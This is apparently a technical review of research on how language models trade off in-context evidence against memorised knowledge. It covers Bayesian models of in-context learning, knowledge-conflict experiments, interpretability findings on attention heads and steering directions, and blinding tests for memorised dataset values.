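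ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a measure of how much more complex that predictor is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and compared the file sizes. The first term plays the role of evidence and the second that of a prior in favour of simple solutions. Three things can then tip the balance:

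- **Training time.** Early in training, the first term is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. The term grows with *T*, and the memorising predictor can eventually take over.
- **Task diversity.** More urns take more space to store, which raises ΔK. They also cover more of the possible colour mixes, so the two predictors give increasingly similar answers and ΔL shrinks. Both changes favour the generalising predictor.
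- **Model size.** Transformers with wider MLP layers memorised more. The formula fits this if larger models pay a smaller penalty for complexity.

Setting η to zero gives the training time at which the model switches to memorising:

$$T^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)}{c\, \Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the switch happen after four times as much training. With enough tasks, it might not happen within any realistic amount of training.

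The formula has only three fitted constants for each kind of task, yet it closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training, including under conditions left out of the fit. For linear regression, another of the three tasks, it explained 97% of the variation on average. But it assumes that only two predictors matter, which the researchers found was true only after a short initial phase of training.

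*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examines how small transformers carry out the two strategies. The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The models generalised by using an induction head to count pairs of symbols. They used a different circuit to memorise, which summarised the whole sequence, identified the chain it came from and retrieved that chain's stored probabilities.

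The outcome depended on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the models memorised without ever learning to count pairs. Between the two, they learned to count pairs and later switched to memorising. Above the second, they apparently kept generalising however long training continued.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to timing. The pair-counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, so it forms first only if memorising takes longer. They attribute the second to limited capacity, because a model with too many chains to store could no longer reliably retrieve any of them. Wurgaft and colleagues instead expect models to keep shifting slowly towards memorising even when there are many tasks. Experiments can't easily settle this, because a very late switch looks the same as no switch in any training run of limited length.

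*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a third explanation, without two competing strategies. It argues that a model moves towards the memorising solution from the start, but early on has learned only the simplest part of it, which happens to be close to the generalising solution. The separate circuits that Gibson and colleagues found are evidence against this, at least for Markov chains, but the two explanations could each be right for different tasks.

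It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Their training text doesn't come from a numbered list of tasks, so nobody can calculate *D* for them.

### When the order of examples matters

These results show that Bayesian formulas can describe what models do. Critics object that a model can behave like a Bayesian without computing anything like Bayes' rule, and that real models don't behave like one consistently.

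One test is whether the order of the evidence matters. If every flip comes from the same coin, a Bayesian's prediction depends only on the number of heads and tails. Starting from a uniform prior, both heads–heads–tails and tails–heads–heads give a probability of 0.60 for another heads. With a discount factor of 0.5, close to the values for several models above, the first sequence gives 0.44 and the second 0.81.

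*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) develops a related test. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a model fills in the rest one by one. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so the model's prediction for patient 100, averaged over many runs, should be the same as its prediction for patient 51. This is the *martingale property*, which exact Bayesian prediction must satisfy whenever the order of the data carries no information.

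Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After seeing 50 real coin flips, most of the models passed when they generated another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. More of them drifted when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

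The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than the others. As the researchers point out, small errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs, so the researchers rely mainly on failures over shorter sequences.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian prediction. But they argue that the important question is how much accuracy a model loses by deviating from it. They measure the loss in bits, as the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's. The average loss from using a single order splits into two parts:

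$$\text{loss with one order} = \text{loss after averaging over orders} + \text{cost of order effects}$$

The second part is zero only if order makes no difference. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's total loss was 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14B version's was 0.011. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, predicting a 58% chance of heads for a fair coin gives a loss of about 0.02 bits. The researchers had mixed 1% random guessing into the models' predictions to avoid probabilities near zero.

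These small losses are weak evidence about whether the models are Bayesian, because after 256 flips almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. Short sequences are a better test. After one flip that lands heads, simple frequency counting gives tails a probability of zero, while a Bayesian still considers tails possible. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple frequencies, and that the difference was greatest when there were few examples. But frequency counting is a weak baseline. They also tried adding one to each count, but this is the same as using a uniform prior, so it is hardly a non-Bayesian method.

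Wurgaft and colleagues also reply that whether a model is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalising predictor is the best solution for the whole family of tasks, and a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity would choose it. Some researchers had called it non-Bayesian because it isn't the best solution for the tasks in the training set. However, someone who can pick the prior after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues' own account is protected from this objection because it also predicts results in conditions that they didn't use to set its constants.

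### From behaviour to computation

Transformers can learn to make accurate Bayesian predictions. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes small transformers that came within 0.001 bits of the exact answer on tasks designed to make memorisation impossible. MLP-only networks of similar capacity did far worse. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that such results don't show that a language model performs Bayesian inference on ordinary prompts.

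In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation itself. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user wanted. The user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price are fixed but hidden from the model. Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of those preferences after each round, and therefore the best recommendation.

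The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes it made when it had little evidence. The other was trained on the flights that users actually wanted. The researchers asked whether each version acted like the ideal assistant, represented its estimates of the user's preferences, used those estimates, and combined them correctly.

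| Test | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Changed its recommendation correctly after patching | 77% | 52% |
| Matched the assistant when a formula used the model's estimates | 86% | 78% |

Before fine-tuning, the model matched the assistant about as often as chance (33%). Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned version, so both passed the order test. Probes also found estimates of the user's preferences in the middle layers of both versions.

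The patching test showed a difference between the two versions that the order test had not. The researchers replaced part of the hidden states with an average from users who, for example, strongly preferred low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations did fairly well, while the other was close to chance. In the upper layers, probes could still read the estimates, but changing those estimates no longer affected the recommendation.

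For the last row of the table, the researchers used the exact formula to calculate the best recommendation from the estimates that the probes had read. This barely improved on the first version's own recommendations (86% against 84%), so that version was already making good use of its estimates. It improved on the second version's recommendations by 9 percentage points, so that version's hidden states contained information that its recommendations didn't fully reflect.

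The second version's estimates were less accurate when measured with probes, so the averages used for patching may have been worse. The low patching score therefore doesn't prove that this version ignored its estimates. When the researchers patched in averages from the first version instead, the score rose from 52% to 61%, still well below 77%. Poor estimates seem to explain part of the difference, and how the model used them seems to explain the rest.

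## When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that Argentina are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. If the prompt contains a report of that final, the model should follow the report. If the prompt contains the false claim that London is the capital of France, the model usually shouldn't follow it. Bayes' rule alone doesn't settle such cases, because the right answer depends on how reliable the document is.

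Two well-known experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether models follow a document that contradicts their stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study, but followed the document about 96% of the time in a study published in 2024.

### Edited passages and fluent ones

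The older study is Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. The researchers took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. One edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany. They summarised such results with a memorisation ratio:

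$$M = \frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers} + \text{swapped answers}}$$

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name, and there were many of these.

The ratio varied so much that 47% is hardly typical. The main model was a version of Google's T5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on questions whose answers did not occur in that data. On questions from the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% in the largest.

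In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write new passages supporting false answers. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website and a royal palace as evidence. When the prompt contained two false passages, ChatGPT kept its own answer only 3.7% of the time and abandoned it in the other 96%. Seven other models kept theirs between 1.7% and 15.8% of the time.

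Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on text with swapped names, and the models kept their stored answers much more often. In one example, the edited text reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The monument is still a clue to the original answer. Both tests used the same models, so the way the researchers wrote the false text must explain much of the gap between the two studies. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency in 31 models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

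Training also contributed to the gap. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with passages from a search system, which didn't always contain the answer, so relying on memory could help the model during training. When they trained it on passages that always contained the answer, it kept its stored answers much less often.

### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies also disagree because they put models in different situations. The experiment used 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each fact, it paired the subject with a random wrong answer in a short statement, such as that John Farrow directed *Breaking Bad*. Five models then faced this statement in three ways:

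- **A document alone.** The prompt contains only the false statement and the question.
- **A document after an answer.** The model answers the question, and the next message tells it that a new source disagrees, gives the false statement and repeats the question.
- **An instruction.** The prompt tells the model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. This test used 100 facts.

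The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Document alone | After answering | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

All five models followed the document essentially every time when instructed to use only it. This instruction therefore made more difference than anything else in the study, at least for the first three models. About a quarter of DeepSeek's responses matched neither the document's answer nor its own, so its 53% rate of following the document doesn't mean that it kept its own answer the other 47% of the time.

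In the first column, one bare sentence overrode most stored answers. A false document can apparently do this without fluent argument or invented evidence, as long as it contains no clues to the true answer. But Jeripity Venkata didn't compare well-written documents with badly written ones, and these models are newer than those in the earlier studies.

It is less clear why answering first makes models more resistant. A shorter version of the test put everything in one message, which began by telling the model its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the document 98% of the time, compared with 84% in the two-step conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the two-step version warned the model that a new source disagreed. A model's answer also becomes part of the prompt once it has been given, so the model could keep that answer by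 copying it.

### Which facts are easiest to override

The models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects, so copying can't be the whole explanation. After answering, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 95% of subjects in the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71% in the third with the most. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 54%, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. Across the models, a 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%.

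Part of this effect may reflect whether a model knew the fact at all. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so for many obscure subjects they probably had no correct stored fact to conflict with the document. In the single-message version, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

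The effect of popularity isn't universal. Fouilhé and colleagues asked models about national capitals and found that how often a country's name occurs in ordinary text had a clear effect in 17 of 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Their word counts may also be a poor guide to Qwen's training data, which isn't public.

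Augenstein reports that how often a fact changes was a better predictor than popularity of whether a document would change a model's answer. False documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time or are disputed. Developers would want the opposite, since changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, for which the number of edits is a poor indication of whether the answer has changed.

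### Problems with the tests

Jeripity Venkata scored responses by searching them for words of six or more letters from the two answers. This can miss a short surname such as Nolan. Word matching can also misjudge a response that mentions the document's answer only to reject it.

Some of the random wrong answers were absurd. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another linked John Farrow to *Breaking Bad*, which first aired more than forty years after he died. A model can reject such claims without having stored the right answer, especially if it has stored a lot about the subject. This could exaggerate the effect of popularity. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 facts on which Llama had resisted a document on its own, the effect of popularity after answering became much weaker but remained statistically significant.

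The wording of the question matters too. For each of many countries, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and compared a plain question with an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The share of answers that matched Qwen3-14B's stored knowledge differed by 95 percentage points between the two formats. Post-training made Qwen3 models give their stored answers less often (by 13 points on average) but made the standard chat versions of Ministral-3 give them more often (by 21 points). A result from one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendency to trust documents.

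When a prompt contains evidence both for and against a model's stored answer, the order of the evidence can strongly affect which answer the model gives. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their stored answer and one contradicting it. Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, and order made little difference to GPT-4.

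Augenstein cautions that the documents real search systems retrieve rarely contradict a model's stored knowledge directly, and that artificial tests overestimate how often models answer from stored knowledge instead of the prompt.

### Heads that hold back copying

Inside the model, a conflict is a competition between logits. Suppose the prompt is "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Induction heads raise the logit of "Indonesian", while the components that retrieve stored facts raise that of "English". The answer depends on the difference,

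$$\Delta = \text{logit(Indonesian)} - \text{logit(English)}$$

and researchers can measure how much each attention head adds to it. In most models that Fouilhé and colleagues examined with the logit lens, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

Earlier studies had found a few late heads that make the difference smaller, which favours the true answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated this work on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Each model read 10,000 prompts like the one above, all about facts that it could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 gave the true answer on only 4% of them. Multiplying the attention from two of these heads to the false word by 10 raised this to 53%. Setting that attention to zero lowered it to below 1%. Multiplying the attention by 100 did too, because such a large change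 disrupts the model.

One of the earlier studies had called these "factual recall heads" and suggested that they suppress false words. Another had argued that one of the heads suppresses copying of any kind. To test this, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, so that copying gave the correct answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced the share of correct answers, but it fell steadily. When they multiplied the attention by 10, the share was below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also". The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

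In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as with "Apple" in "Apple Watch". With the attention heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so much of the apparent gain in recall may have come from copying the answer from the subject's name. Pythia relied less on this copying. When the name didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads still raised Pythia's share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

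### Why the same head can help either side

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, show that the same attention head can favour the prompt in one context and memory in another. In Gemma 2B, removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's false answer by 0.13 when the falsehood was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the falsehood was a fluent passage. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer in the single-sentence test, removing two of them had the opposite effect in the passage test. Campregher and colleagues also found a head in Pythia that favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language.

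The effects of changing several heads don't add up. Given a fluent false passage, Gemma assigned the stored answer a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the head that most suppressed this answer raised the probability to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. To address this, they run the model twice. They record the outputs of selected heads in the first run, without changes, and add scaled copies of those outputs in the second.

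*ParamMute* (2025) weakens the MLP layers that supply stored answers to make models rely more on retrieved documents. In 11 of 50 errors the model still made, which were reviewed by hand, it had gone back to its stored answer, often for dates, counts or names. In eight of those 11, it gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts. Some facts therefore seem to remain despite the weakening, although a sample of errors can't show how common this is.

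A model's weights can also contain contradictory information, for example because its training texts disagreed. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found in *Where Knowledge Collides* that models often resolve such conflicts in their final layers, but found no attention heads that do this for every kind of fact.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer change the model's confidence with little effect on how it ranks possible answers. Researchers call them *entropy neurons*, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. If "Apple" has a logit of 4 and "Google" a logit of 2, "Apple" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Halving both logits reduces this to e ≈ 2.7 times, but "Apple" still ranks first.

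An entropy neuron can have this effect because it writes mostly to directions in the hidden state that the output matrix nearly ignores. This makes the hidden state longer without favouring any word. The model's final rescaling step then shrinks the whole hidden state, and all the logits shrink with it. To find such neurons, researchers calculate how much of a neuron's output vector *w* lies in the ignored directions *V*₀:

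$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^T w\|}{\|w\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the neuron has almost no direct effect on the logits.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt. In the small model Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 such neurons, about 0.15% of the last layer, with their averages. For one prompt, which falsely stated that Google released Mac OS X Panther, the replacement changed the model's answer from Apple to Google.

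Such changes were rare. Of the answers that had matched stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source. Of these, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figure was 6.2%. For Pythia-1.4B and Mistral 7B, the results differed less from those for random neurons.

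Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge. Their figures fit a smaller role, in which the neurons weakly suppress copying from the prompt but rarely determine whether the model answers with a stored fact. Shrinking all the logits evenly can't explain why the model's answers switched, because that leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged and the model always picked the top-ranked token. The neurons must have changed the ranking slightly in some other way.

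### A direction that switches the source

Since an instruction can make a model use or ignore a document, something in the model's hidden states must represent that choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for this representation in Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned the model to reliably follow instructions either to ignore a document or to use only that document. They then gave it pairs of prompts with the same false document and the same question but opposite instructions.

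They then patched the attention heads' outputs at the last token from one prompt into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The document's answer became visible only after about layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 seem to carry the choice of source, which later layers use to fetch the answer.

Next, they searched for a single direction in the hidden state after layer 16 that represents this choice. If *u* is a vector of length 1 and *h* is the hidden state, the number *u* · *h* measures how far *h* points in the direction *u*. The researchers trained *u* so that replacing this one number with its value from the other prompt would produce the other prompt's answer. After that, they could set the number to any value *c* by hand:

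$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

With *c* = 6 the model tends to answer from the document, and with *c* = −6 from memory.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the document's answer with one setting and the stored answer with the other. This steering worked on 83% of questions without any instruction in the prompt, while the written instruction without steering worked on 95%. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the chat version of Llama they had not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning probably didn't create it. It also worked in the base model when the prompt contained ten examples, but never without them. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

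The experiment shows that changing this number is enough to switch the source in many cases. It doesn't show that the number determines the source in every conflict, particularly when the prompt gives no instruction. Steering also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the document than when it had to use the document in an intermediate step of a calculation.

### When the sources support each other

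A single direction is enough when the model chooses between the document and its memory, but the document can also agree with a stored fact, or each source can supply half of an answer. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that these cases need two numbers. A single number measuring how much more the model relies on the document than on memory would be zero if both contributed a lot equally, and also if neither contributed anything.

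They therefore split the hidden state into a document direction *u*_c, a memory direction *u*_p at right angles to it, and everything else:

$$h = \text{rest} + c\,u_c + p\,u_p$$

With one direction, the values for conflicting, supporting and other cases overlapped and centred near zero. Two directions captured nearly all the variation between the cases. These results are a fair argument against using a single direction for every case, but they don't contradict the findings of Minder and colleagues, who studied only conflicts.

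The model's answers tended to align more with the document direction when the sources conflicted, and more with the memory direction when the sources agreed. The type of question may explain some of this difference, because most of the conflicts came from two datasets of invented claims, while the cases of agreement came mainly from two datasets of common-sense and reasoning questions.

Islam and colleagues also tracked the two sources while a model wrote an explanation, using the memory share, |p| / (|p| + |c|). This measure combines the two numbers into one, so a share of 0.5 could again mean that both sources contributed a lot or that both contributed little. The average memory share was 0.54 in passages with unsupported claims and 0.51 in the others. Although this difference is small, adjusting both directions reduced the number of responses with unsupported claims from 243 to 193 out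 of 450. A method that doesn't use these directions achieved a larger reduction, so relying too much on memory is probably only one cause of such claims.

### Irrelevant text

A document can displace a stored answer without contradicting it. Xie and colleagues gave models questions that they had previously answered from memory, together with a retrieved passage unrelated to the answer. Llama 2 7B then gave its stored answer 6% of the time and chose an irrelevant answer 92% of the time. ChatGPT gave its stored answer 10% of the time and answered that it was uncertain 72% of the time.

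The prompt included an instruction to answer from the evidence, so ChatGPT's answer of "uncertain" was a reasonable response to a useless passage, and it may still have been able to retrieve the fact. Llama instead took an answer from text that didn't support it. When the prompt also included one passage for the stored answer and one against it, a single irrelevant passage rarely led either model to an irrelevant answer. With three irrelevant passages, Llama gave an irrelevant answer 13% of the time.

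*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that search for documents several times before answering a scientific question. Some models answered correctly from memory but incorrectly once they could search. One cause was an irrelevant document early in the search, which led the model to abandon a correct first guess.

Irrelevant text can also affect whether a model gives a stored fact or repeats a false statement from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false claim about a capital and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, the share of false answers from Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text lowered the share, by up to 28 points for Qwen3 and 39 points for Ministral-3. When the inserted text was a list of true capitals of other countries,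 Pythia models of almost every size gave the false answer less often. The list may have acted as a set of examples showing that the task was to give real capitals.

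## Finding the source by changing the prompt

Outside researchers usually can't inspect a commercial model's weights or training data, but they can change a prompt and see how the answer changes. Each kind of change cuts the model off from some sources and leaves others available:

| Change to the prompt | What it disables | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage or examples but keep the question | Most prompt information | Stored facts, memorised test answers, priors, and clues in the question |
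| Remove one part | Information found only in that part | The rest of the prompt and everything in the weights |
| Swap one detail, such as a name | Nothing, but two sources now point to different answers | Both sources, so what matters is which one the answer follows |
| Rename everything consistently | Facts and priors tied to the familiar names | Patterns within the prompt |
| Transform the scale of the answers | Repeating a memorised value as it stands | Patterns within the prompt, and recall by a model that works out the transformation |
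| Vary the number of examples | With no examples, in-context learning | Everything in the weights, though many examples may outweigh it |

If the model still answers correctly after a change, the remaining sources must be enough. That doesn't mean it was relying on them before.

### Taking the input away

*LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on sentences from published grammars of 18 little-studied languages. Each sentence had one word hidden, and the models had to choose it from four options. Given only the sentence, they were right 30% to 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of possible contamination, because the grammars are freely available online.

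A model could also score above 25% by picking whichever option was most like the others, because one wrong option resembled the right answer in form and another resembled it in meaning. About a third of the questions were about Papuan Malay, which is related to Indonesian, or Pichi, a creole based on English, so knowledge of Indonesian or English could have helped too. Showing the models the four options without the sentence would reveal how well they can score from the options alone.

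### Six levels of blinding

In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) hid information from models in stages, which they call blinding. Removing the whole input at once reveals little about how a model combines it with stored knowledge. They tested the small, medium and large versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on predicting one of three properties of a molecule: its solubility in water, its lipophilicity (how it divides between an oily liquid and water), or its atomisation energy (the energy needed to split it into atoms). The three datasets all date from before 2018, so the models could have seen the values in training.

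Each prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 example molecules with their values. The molecules were written as SMILES strings, a notation in which phenol, for example, is Oc1ccccc1. With 1,000 examples, the researchers compared six levels of blinding:

| Level | What the prompt calls the property | Molecules | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its name, such as "log solubility" | Original | Original |
| 2 | Its name or a close description | Original | Transformed |
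| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Original | Transformed |
| 5 | "Sample property" | Disguised | Original |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Disguised | Transformed |

To disguise the molecules, Busch and colleagues replaced each symbol with another throughout, so that phenol might become Kq1qqqqq1. The pattern of the string stays the same, but the model can no longer tell which symbol is carbon. To transform the values, they reversed their order and stretched them to a scale from 0 to 100:

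$$y' = 100 \times \frac{y_{\max} - y}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

For instance, if the values run from −10 to 0, −3 becomes 30. The researchers converted the predictions back, then scored them by their correlation with the true values, which doesn't depend on the scale.

At level 1, a model can use memorised values, learned information about the property, general chemistry and the examples. At level 6, it should be able to use only the examples.

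### Testing for memorised digits

Before interpreting the levels, Busch and colleagues checked whether the models had simply memorised the datasets. They named the property and asked for a number, without giving any examples. If the true value is −3.47, a model that has memorised it will answer −3.47, while a model that makes a rough estimate may get the 3 right but then has only about a 10% chance of also getting the 4, because there are ten possible digits.

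If *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the shares of predictions that match the true value to one, two and three significant digits, the test calculates

$$\text{second-digit retention} = \frac{m_2}{m_1}, \qquad \text{third-digit retention} = \frac{m_3}{m_2}$$

Both should be near 10% for rough estimates and near 100% for memorised values. The table gives pooled results for all nine models, except for the correlation, which is the median across models.

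| Data | Correlation | Second-digit retention | Third-digit retention | Three digits match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia | 0.88 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 42.2% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.33% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.33% |
| Antiviral potency, published in 2025 | 0.37 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.13% |
| Atomisation energy | 0.01 | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.16% |

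The atomic weights and boiling points show that the test detects memorised values. The antiviral data show what the results look like when a model can partly predict a property but can't have memorised the values, because these data came out after the models' training cutoffs. The models predicted them with a correlation of 0.37, and retention was still about 10%. The lipophilicity results look almost the same, so their correlation of 0.39 doesn't require memorised values.

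Second-digit retention for atomisation energy was higher, at 17.8%. The second digits in that dataset are unevenly distributed, which makes chance matches more common. The third-digit rate fell to 7.6%, but if the model had been recalling the numbers, the later digits should have stayed correct too.

The test is better at ruling out exact recall than at proving it. A model that could predict a property very precisely would get the second digit right more than 10% of the time even if it had memorised nothing. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect a vague memory that a compound's value is "about −3.5". The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which can make rare facts harder to recall.

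### What blinding changed

These are the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, with 1,000 examples:

| Property | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Atomisation energy | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

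For lipophilicity, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and it fell for eight of the nine models. The predictions evidently depended on information that blinding removed. Busch and colleagues write that such a collapse indicates contamination or shallow heuristics, but they found no sign of contamination in their digit test. The largest drop for a single kind of change, from 0.65 at level 3 to 0.42 at level 5, came from disguising the molecules. This prevents a model from using anything it has learned about what the symbols mean, including sound chemistry.

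For solubility, the correlation only fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the examples were almost enough on their own. The model may not have learned much chemistry from them, though. A simple regression using only the character counts in each molecule's string reached 0.89 for solubility, 0.40 for lipophilicity and 0.90 for atomisation energy. None of the language models clearly beat it when fully blinded.

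Across the nine models and three datasets, the correlation was lower with 60 examples than with none in 19 of 27 cases, and higher with 1,000 than with 60 in 21 of 27. The drop at 60 is odd because a model that followed Bayes' rule should, on average, improve with more evidence. Busch and colleagues suggest that 60 examples were enough to interfere with the models' prior knowledge but too few to replace it.

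But the prompts and the test molecules also differed. With no examples, the model was asked only for a number. With 60 examples, it was told to find similar molecules and calculate a weighted average of their values, so a model that followed the instructions would set aside its own estimate. With only 60 molecules to choose from, that average can easily be worse than the model's own estimate. The result in 19 of 27 cases is statistically significant (p = 0.026) only if the cases are independent, which is doubtful because nine models shared each dataset. A fairer test would use the same prompt with 0, 5, 20 and 60 examples.

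Hiding information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on atomisation energy from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6. Busch and colleagues conclude that the property's name had triggered misleading associations. But nearly all of the gain (0.37 of 0.38) had appeared by level 4, which both hides the name and transforms the values. The original values range from about −500 to −2,500, and GPT-5 also did much better when they were rescaled, so the scale may have been the problem rather than the name. Across all models and datasets, hiding the name alone made no consistent difference.

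### Blinding values that a model knows

Busch and colleagues also tried the six levels on the boiling points, which the models had largely memorised. If blinding works, second-digit retention should fall to about 10%.

Hiding the property's name barely lowered retention, from 87% at level 1 to 83% at level 3, presumably because the models inferred from the examples that the numbers were boiling points. Transforming the values lowered it to 52%, and doing both lowered it to 27%. Retention came close to chance only when the prompt disguised the substances, at 18% with the original values and 13% with transformed ones.

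The transformation stopped the weaker models but not the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had 79% retention when the values were transformed and the property was named. It must have recalled the boiling points, worked out the new scale from the examples and converted its answers.

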